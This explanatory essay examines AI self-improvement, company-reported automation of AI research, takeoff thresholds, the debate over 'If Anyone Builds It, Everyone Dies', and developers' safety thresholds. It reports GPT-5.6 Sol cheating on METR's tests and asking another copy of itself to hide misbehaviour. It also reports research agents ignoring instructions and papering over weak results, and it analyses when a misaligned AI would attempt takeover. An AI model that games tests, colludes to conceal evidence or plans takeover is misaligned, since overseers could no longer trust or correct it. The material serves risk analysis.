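*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out how to improve a program after people decide what to improve. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database, shows it to a language model along with other versions and their scores, and asks for changes to particular lines. It runs the changed program, scores it and adds it to the database. A fast Gemini model supplies many suggestions, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. Users can also set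 easy tests that a version must pass before it reaches tests that need more computation.

The argument from natural selection is weak on practicality, so the number of trials matters. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed millions of suggestions to evolve 10 or 20 lines of code. Novikov and colleagues found that thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve, which can evolve hundreds of lines. Each trial can therefore use much more computing, up to about 100 hours. A language model that has learned from human code evidently proposes far better changes than random mutation, even if most of them fail.

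Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) gives these results from the company's own systems:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to computers in data centres | Recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power |
| The way Gemini's training splits up large matrix multiplications | 23% faster, which cuts total training time by 1% |
| Low-level chip instructions for a common step in language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
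| An arithmetic circuit in a future AI chip | Removes unnecessary bits |

AlphaEvolve made one step of Gemini's training 23 percent faster, but this shortened the training by only 1 percent, so that step must have taken up about a twentieth of the time. Making it instant would have shortened training by only about 5 percent. Halving the training time would take about 69 separate savings of 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms roughly triples every year, which is equivalent to about 109 such savings.

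AlphaEvolve works better with better language models, and it has made those models slightly cheaper to train, which creates a feedback loop. It has also cut this kind of optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. But people chose the problems, wrote the scoring functions, decided which results to use and trained the next Gemini.

Writing a scoring function can be a large part of the work. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that people have to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand for each problem, and that running it is often the slowest part of the process. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve in mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also can't work on problems that require experiments done by hand.

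A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what a computer keeps in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) report in an update to their post that AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google's cloud customers in July 2026. Google therefore has a commercial interest in these figures, and it measured most of them itself.

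### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic says "We are not there yet". Fortune (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and that engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025.

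These figures measure quantity. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and its engineers estimate a fourfold gain. Claude's share of the code also differs from its share of the work, because somebody still has to decide what the code should do and check whether it does.

In another of Anthropic's tests, which is closer to research, the company gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to *The Research Loop*, an online article about the report, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

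The comparison shows that Claude has improved greatly at this kind of task. But the speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original code was, so Claude couldn't necessarily make Anthropic's main training runs 52 times as fast. In METR's NanoGPT trial, where people had already heavily optimised the code, progress soon roughly levelled off.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make this estimate, and people still supervised the work. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have become about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because Claude's work takes time and people have to check it, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 percent.

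In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a whole night on a failed approach also adds to the total.

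OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 70 percent of all four-to-eight-hour tasks, for instance, they completed fewer than 35 percent without help.

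The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also grown. High-level planning still made up a very small share of the agents' output. People set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or release a system. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as the measured figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

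Both companies measured themselves using private data, so outsiders can't repeat the calculations. Both also had commercial reasons to appear advanced. Fortune notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its June report.

### Two research questions without a score to improve

Most tests of automated AI research give an agent a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do research without such a number. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the findings. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for computing, and web access.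 The human researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all of the engineering without human help. Even so, the authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
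| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches similar to the original authors'. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with time left and more than half of the model budget unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success. They also ignored explicit instructions, including a strict length limit.

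The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and found many of the faults that human reviewers later raised. The check therefore worked fairly well, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to change the research itself. Even with a good test, there is nothing worth keeping if an AI only proposes small variations on an approach that doesn't work.

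Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software around it, and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, they studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. People who have spent months on a question may also prefer their own way of answering it.

AI systems have had papers accepted at research conferences. One of three papers from an automated system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. Another system, Zochi, got a paper into the main programme of a language research conference the same year, though people helped prepare the manuscript. But acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted ones would have been rejected if the process had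 been repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones accepted.

An AI can help build its successor without being able to write a publishable paper, because much of the work of making a better model is engineering, which the agents did well. The experiment is stronger evidence that a company couldn't hand entire projects to such agents and let them decide what to try next. It covers only the models of mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with the newer Claude models Opus 5 and Fable 5.

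### A measurement that depends on cheating

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a task the model can complete half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR works this out by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

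The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

A model that cheats on a task may or may not have been able to do it honestly, so none of these rules gives the right answer. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI ability. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review concerned confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

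A model with these habits can still be useful to researchers who check its work. But in a closed loop, where AI systems build their successors without people, the same model would run the tests that decide whether its successor is any good. Having a second AI check its work might not be enough. METR reports that OpenAI had shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, but would be more worried if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

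### How far the loop is from closing

Unreliable and opaque AI systems already speed up work on their successors, so the first step of the argument has held up in practice. It is less clear how much AI has sped up progress overall. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that the company could attribute to AI.

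This doesn't necessarily conflict with reports that Anthropic may be advancing twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, which is METR's guess, then by simple addition AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, just short of a doubling. Extra staff, computing power and human ideas would account for the rest. The speed-up could also be one of the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues predict.

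OpenAI has given one of the more direct public examples of one model helping to make another. In July 2026 it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. Even if the claim is accurate, saving researchers weeks on a smaller model falls far short of building a more capable successor without them.

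To demonstrate a closed loop, an AI would have to choose the experiments, train a more capable successor and verify the result without human help. The successor would then have to do the same job better. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

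## Where the point of no return would lie

People might still be able to switch off an AI that improved without human help. They might also lose control of an AI that needed human researchers for every advance. Writers on takeoff often treat these as a single event and assume that everybody would notice it. It helps to separate three moments:

- the self-sustaining threshold, the level of ability at which AI improvement continues and accelerates without human researchers
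- the point of no return, after which people could no longer stop or correct an AI whose goals are wrong
- recognition, when people with the power to act accept that AI has passed either of these or soon will

The self-sustaining threshold depends on how good AI is at AI research and on how much a shortage of chips and experiments holds it back. The point of no return depends on how an AI's capabilities compare with the strength of human opposition. How soon people notice that either has been passed depends on measurement and politics, and they could easily notice late. At the time, a rush into the singularity could look much like the early boom of a new technology, such as the personal computer. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a LessWrong post, asks which of the two people will see when they look back on the present.

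### Six possible orders

The three moments could come in any order.

| Order | What follows |
|---|---|
| Recognition, self-sustaining threshold, point of no return | People can decide beforehand whether to let improvement run by itself, and can still stop it later |
| Recognition, point of no return, self-sustaining threshold | People see the danger in time, but it comes from an AI that cannot yet improve without them |
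| Self-sustaining threshold, recognition, point of no return | Improvement is already running when people react, so the outcome depends on how much time is left |
| Self-sustaining threshold, point of no return, recognition | The AI is out of reach before anybody reacts, as in a FOOM |
| Point of no return, recognition, self-sustaining threshold | People discover that they have lost control to an AI that still needs human researchers |
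| Point of no return, self-sustaining threshold, recognition | People lose control without noticing, and the AI then starts to improve by itself |

People have a chance to keep control only if they recognize the danger before the point of no return. The self-sustaining threshold affects how much time they have and which warning signs are useful. A government that watched only for runaway improvement would miss an AI that could take control without it. Such an AI might even get people to continue the research by paying or deceiving them.

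If improvement is already sustaining itself when people notice, they need enough time to respond. Suppose that ability has to double n times between the self-sustaining threshold and the point of no return, and that each doubling takes d months. The time to spare is then

n × d − (months until recognition + months needed to act)

In the table, n is 5, and recognition and action together take a year.

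| Time per doubling | From the threshold to the point of no return | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30 months | 18 months |
| 3 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| 1 month | 5 months | none (7 months too late) |

If the first doubling takes six months and the returns to research, r, are 2, each doubling is shorter than the last and all five take about 17 months. That leaves five months to spare. But nobody knows n, and if the point of no return comes first, there is no spare time.

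Exponential growth also tends to go unnoticed until late. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI to bacteria that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then covers the dish within hours. A colony that will fill the dish at noon covers about a thousandth of it at two in the morning. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people will by default have no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

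People may also recognise the danger and still not act. One LessWrong reader suggested that the point of no return could come well before any AI takes control, because society may lose the will to stop. The reader pointed out that within about five years a lot of stock market value had come to depend on investment in AI, and that people were already using this as an argument against a ban.

### The slide, the edge and the fall

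In September 2021, commenting on a discussion between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Jaan Tallinn tried to illustrate Yudkowsky's view by describing a "pit of generality" somewhere among all possible thinking systems. In this picture, an AI that gets close enough to the edge is bound to keep improving, with catastrophic results. Tallinn added that the sudden change could come from recursive self-improvement, or simply from turning up the settings of an ordinary training experiment.

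Yudkowsky replied that these were two separate claims. He was nearly certain that an AI above some level could climb to superintelligence, unless its makers had somehow got it to accept correction. He was much less certain about what would happen before that. Ability might rise quickly just because developers used more processors or trained for longer. The two men settled on three words for this:

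- the slide is a rapid rise in ability through scale
- the edge is the level past which an AI can climb the rest of the way
- the fall is the climb to superintelligence

Yudkowsky didn't claim to know how fast AI would improve as developers trained larger models, or whether that improvement would still be under way when an AI reached the point of no return. If it were, observers would see one continuous burst of progress with two different causes. The difference matters for stopping it, because before that point developers can halt progress by not training a larger model, while after it the AI's own work also drives improvement.

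He also expected that methods that scale easily would be the first to do anything interesting, so developers would probably reach the edge with the kind of AI that was easiest to push over it. Tallinn thought there was a limit to how sharp the edge could be, because evolution seems to have left humans balanced right on it.

The main evidence for such an edge in If Anyone Builds It is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger, and they grew gradually. The supplement suggests that a model three or four times larger than today's might therefore be enough, or that it might take a new design and a decade of research. It also gives figures that seem to weaken the comparison. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate, about 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase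 amounts to at least five steps as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. The models became far more useful, but GPT-4 did not go over the edge, so size alone is a poor guide to where the edge is.

### Crossing the threshold by accident

If a flawed AI can build a better one despite frequent mistakes and without understanding what it is doing, developers could cross the self-sustaining threshold without foreseeing or intending it. The loop in which AI improves AI research recently had a strength of about 0.6, by Cunningham and colleagues' figures, and it sustains itself above 1. A better automatic test, a cheaper model or a delivery of chips might one day raise it from 0.95 to 1.05, and developers would have ordinary business reasons for pursuing all three.

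The AI in that loop could also be well below human level in many skills other than AI research. Anyone waiting for an AI that matched humans at everything would still be waiting after improvement had become self-sustaining. If Anyone Builds It makes the related point that some abilities have to work together, so an AI might lag behind early humans in something like long-term memory and still make a big jump once it gained the last ability it needed.

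An AI with such uneven abilities probably could not resist people who wanted to shut it down, so the point of no return would still lie ahead. A loop that barely sustains itself also grows slowly. If k is 1.05 and each generation is a new model that takes three months to train, the gain per generation is only about 2.7 times as large after twenty generations, or five years. Crossing the threshold by accident becomes dangerous if k keeps rising as the AI improves, because people may then spend the slow period thinking that nothing has changed.

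### Why Fermi could stop

Fermi deliberately let his pile run past k = 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction. Because he already understood k before the pile crossed that threshold, he could shut it down in time, and it never reached a point of no return.

*If Anyone Builds It* also uses nuclear fission to show that a small, smooth change in k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, can have an abrupt effect. According to the supplement, people are "flying blind" with AI because nobody knows which changes to the human brain were decisive or how far today's models are from an equivalent change.

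A developer who couldn't calculate k might still hold chips and staff constant for a while to see whether progress slowed, but companies in a race have little reason to do that.

### Does the case for catastrophe need FOOM?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would have goals nobody chose and would kill everyone in pursuing them. They add that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test", since nobody would be left alive to learn from a failure.

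Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, objected that the claim that people will have only one shot depends on an intelligence explosion, which the book hardly mentions. In her original version, she called this idea "load-bearing for everything that follows" and complained that it got two sentences in the introduction. She argued that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, people will have more than one shot. She thinks the single-shot claim assumes that superintelligence will be so different from today's AI that studying today's AI teaches us nothing. She also recalled that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, whereas models have spent years there. In her revised version, she reports that Yudkowsky denies that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff, but she still thinks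 they do.

Max Harms of MIRI argues in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that catastrophe doesn't require FOOM. He considers an intelligence explosion at least somewhat likely, but expects catastrophe even if progress is slow. He points out that Sable, the AI in the fictional scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, can't improve itself much until after it has taken control. The two wrote the scenario that way to show that the danger doesn't depend on runaway improvement. In that story, the point of no return comes before the self-sustaining threshold.

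Harms also distinguishes how many attempts people get from how useful their earlier work is. He imagines an asteroid that people detect so late that they have only one chance to deflect it. Everything they know about spacecraft is relevant, but they still have only one chance because the consequences of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible, whether or not the asteroid resembles anything they have dealt with before.

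In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier agreed that her wording about FOOM had been inaccurate, but maintained that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the dangerous AI and earlier ones. In the book's story, the AI, Sable, thinks for sixteen hours overnight and devises a workable escape plan, reasoning in a way that its makers' safeguards don't catch. Another commenter said that earlier models in the story have had similar thoughts, and that the three technical advances behind Sable are no stranger than those between real generations of models. A third commenter granted that the story could have been more continuous, since Sable's sudden gain also breaks the monitoring.

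Much of the dispute is about certainty. Collier said she would agree with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die, but she objects to the claim that everyone certainly will, because gradual progress gives people a good chance to learn. A critic of *The Problem*, MIRI's summary of its case, similarly wrote that three years with AIs of nearly human ability would make the likelihood of a takeover much more complicated to analyse. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that its conclusion requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us, at whatever speed. That is enough to show that a slow takeoff could end in catastrophe, but to show that it must, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that people would learn too little along the way.

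### One critical attempt or many

A commenter on Harms's reply made the gradualist case more strongly than Collier had. In the commenter's view, FOOM means that a company's experiment quickly becomes able to take over the world, and any mistake in its goals becomes permanent. If AI instead gains control gradually and through many systems, no single release has to be perfect. Developers can release a flawed model, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next one, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved badly in 2023.

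The commenter compared this to genetic engineering. If people kept improving human genes, their descendants would eventually surpass unmodified humans in every way, and might be able to seize power by force. But there would be no single day when someone created "the superhuman". The enhanced people would more likely move into important jobs and accumulate wealth over generations.

Another reader replied that the argument is about the first AI, or group of AIs, that people could not contain if its goals were wrong. One could argue that no such AI will ever exist because defences will keep up at every step. One could also accept that it will exist but expect people to be much better prepared by then, with earlier AIs to help them. Gradual change makes both outcomes more plausible but doesn't guarantee either. Another critic said such a system would be better described as the last try than the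 first.

Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) ties the first critical try to the first time, if there is one, that AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, whether one AI could do it alone or it would take several. Carlsmith wants people to make sure that no single AI is ever in that position. He thinks it would be harder to avoid giving AIs that power collectively while still using superhuman systems throughout the economy. There may therefore still be a point of no return even if power is spread among so many AIs that none could take over alone.

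Collier doubts that the point of no return lies at any fixed level of intelligence, because whether an AI can take over also depends on how people, and the AIs working with them, respond. The biologists she asked were sceptical that an AI could design the weapons in takeover stories without many rounds of slow experiments. She expects AIs to exceed human experts over a wide range of abilities before any could take over alone. Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), adds that people will also have better AI for defence and for research on control. The point of no return may therefore move further away as AI improves, if people can trust the AIs they rely on.

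### What weak systems can teach about strong ones

Barak, an alignment researcher, concludes that people will have several chances, because AIs won't go from cheerful assistants to world destroyers "in a heartbeat". He expects increasingly large accidents long before then. In 2026, AI agents took harmful actions that nobody had authorised, with no takeoff under way, so AI can be dangerous before it reaches the self-sustaining threshold.

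A reply in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that change may be continuous. It says that failures people can observe and learn from come Before, and failures that kill the observer come After. It adds, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Bob, a candidate for dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first is a poor test because the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so he may behave well there but abuse his power once he has an army.

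Barak answered that there would be many Bobs. They would start as interns, then manage other Bobs, then perhaps govern a real town and a province. All of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which he finds very unlikely. If catastrophe came anyway, people would have "had many shots and missed them all".

A simple calculation shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose an AI with the wrong goals gives a value of 1 to taking control, 0 to trying and failing, and b to carrying on obediently. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, the AI does better by trying when

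p > b

An AI that expects to do well by waiting might have a b of 0.9. It behaves perfectly until an attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, even if its abilities have been rising smoothly for years. If it expects its makers to replace it next month, b might be 0.05, and an attempt made as soon as p passes that level would fail about 19 times out of 20. These failures would give people the warnings that Barak expects. One reader similarly suggested that an AI might try with a 10 percent chance of success because it expected more powerful AIs to come later. Today's models don't weigh their chances this carefully, which makes their failures easier to see but less like the failures that matter most.

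Another reader distinguished two levels of ability. Above level X, AIs can reliably avoid detection, but they can't take over until they reach a much higher level, Y. Researchers can therefore catch and study only the AIs below X, and have to hope that what they learn still applies at Y. Barak thinks a tendency to pursue the wrong goals would change gradually from model to model, so it would show up first in models too weak to hide it. But if developers only train away the visible signs, the tendency may remain after the evidence of it is gone.

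Engineers sometimes get a difficult thing right the first time. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* gives the example of the moon landing, which people prepared for in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. A participant in the discussion of Barak's post observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. It is an open question whether an AI's behaviour would carry over as well once it had a real chance to take over. Harms thinks it could go either way, and points out that people may learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but don't gain experience with one strong enough to succeed.

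Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy that relies on lessons from early systems. Even if developers can't give an AI the right goals on the first attempt, they can build safeguards that catch a model with the wrong goals and let them correct it. This can work only before the point of no return, and only if people act on what the safeguards find. Barak concedes that people might see the failures and explain them away.

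## How AI developers define a dangerous level of self-improvement

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for self-improvement at which they promise to strengthen their safeguards or stop. The companies are trying to settle in advance what counts as dangerous, so that nobody has to argue about it during a rapid acceleration. The thresholds are voluntary, and each company judges for itself whether it has reached one. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached its threshold.

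### The thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has one threshold that a company can cross in two ways. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has separate levels for acceleration and automation.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | Main response |
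|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Published safety goals and outside review, with delays only in some circumstances |
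| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Still stronger security and a safety review |

OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist a leading indicator, because it would appear before most of the acceleration, and the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator. Its example of the speed-up is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. Automated tests with preset scores provide the first evidence. An internal group of senior staff then considers everything known about the model and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders make the decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

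*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on a mirror of LessWrong, objects that OpenAI has not defined a "superhuman research-scientist" or the safeguards that would allow development to resume. It also notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. METR assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but cheating spoiled the main measurement.

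OpenAI's framework also covers cybersecurity, where a Critical finding gives some idea of what a halt might involve. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Fortune quoted experts who suspected that OpenAI had already crossed the Critical threshold and wanted it to explain how the threshold worked. In August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a new model, Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training. The company worked on its safeguards and began releasing Astra in September. A halt can therefore be short, since OpenAI also decides when its safeguards are good enough.

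### What a doubling means

Anthropic measures a doubling against the fastest pace of progress sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. At twice that pace, AI abilities improve as much in one year as they used to in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, which together makes training nine times as effective. Doubling that pace would make training 81 times as effective in a year (9 × 9), not 18 times.

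If AI speeds up only the algorithms, it would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the pace overall. Computing power would still grow threefold a year, so algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of progress in one, to bring the total to 81-fold.

Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of AI progress to double, not just researchers' productivity. The company clarified this in April 2026 after readers noticed that the wording could mean either. The policy also requires that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend points to still faster progress. A doubling that Anthropic expects but that hasn't happened yet also counts.

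In July Anthropic also clarified that AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. For example, if ideas were getting harder to find and progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, then AI that restores the old pace has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened. Anthropic does not count this, reasoning that a steady trend may simply continue. That is sensible if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

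### What happens after Anthropic's alarm

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. These include researching how to protect models from the best-equipped attackers, and logging all critical development work so that AI can search the logs for misconduct by people or other AIs. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

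Some of this work was finished or under way before the alarm. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed another goal, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, on 6 October. Crossing the threshold does add a new obligation. If Anthropic removes so much from the public version of a risk report that readers can't judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer has to see the full version and comment publicly.

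Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. As long as it believes it has a significant lead, it must then make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when every competitor with a comparable model can already make such a case. Anthropic must then match them before it continues.

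Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to one, reasoning that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI makes a narrower allowance for the same problem. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system with weaker ones, but only if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

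### Why a doubling is hard to measure

Anthropic can't observe how fast it would have progressed without Claude. It can only compare its progress with its own past, when it had fewer people and chips, and estimate how much of the difference AI caused. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks on this question. It found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values well below and well above a doubling.

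The answer also depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 in September and later about 1.7, and that recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Thezvi accepts that one could argue from the public models alone that the pace jumped once and otherwise stayed the same. People outside the company therefore can't apply the measure without its help.

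They also depend on how the company rates itself. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them around 12 times as productive. Like the engineers' earlier fourfold estimate, this may be too high, and it covers only part of what determines progress. The difference from the 1.9 figure may also be partly because that figure averages a whole year, while the best model is new.

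Anthropic has also used its own models to estimate how much of its research Claude leads. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment, the risk that its AI has goals nobody intended. That review is of little use if Claude itself has such goals. Anthropic's policy accounts for this by recommending that, at this threshold, risk assessors allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

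### The cost of waiting for proof

A better research method improves test scores only after someone has used it to train a model, and one good model may be luck, so a speed-up in AI progress takes time to confirm. If it takes three months to confirm that the pace has doubled, AI advances in those months as much as it would have in six months at the old pace. In general, the progress made before confirmation, measured in months at the old pace, is the speed-up multiplied by the number of months needed to confirm it.

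| Pace, compared with the old one | Three months to confirm | Six months to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months of old progress | 12 months |
| 5 times | 15 months | 30 months |

The second row is relevant to OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires a fivefold speed-up to last for several months. If "several" means three, more than a year's worth of progress at the 2024 pace happens before the indicator is met. Even more happens if the pace is still rising. If it climbs steadily from two to four times the old pace over three months, nine months' worth of progress at the old pace happens in that time.

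Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Almost four months after mid-July, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. At 1.9 times the old pace, that delay is equivalent to more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

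On 2 November, Anthropic told American regulators in its share prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted it had not always recognised sharp accelerations promptly and might miss them in future. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a safety report on 9 November for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus saying that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

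Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. By acting on a forecast, Anthropic avoided some of the delay of waiting for proof. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and thezvi notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report. That analysis matters a great deal for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

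### Would a flawed AI trigger the alarm?

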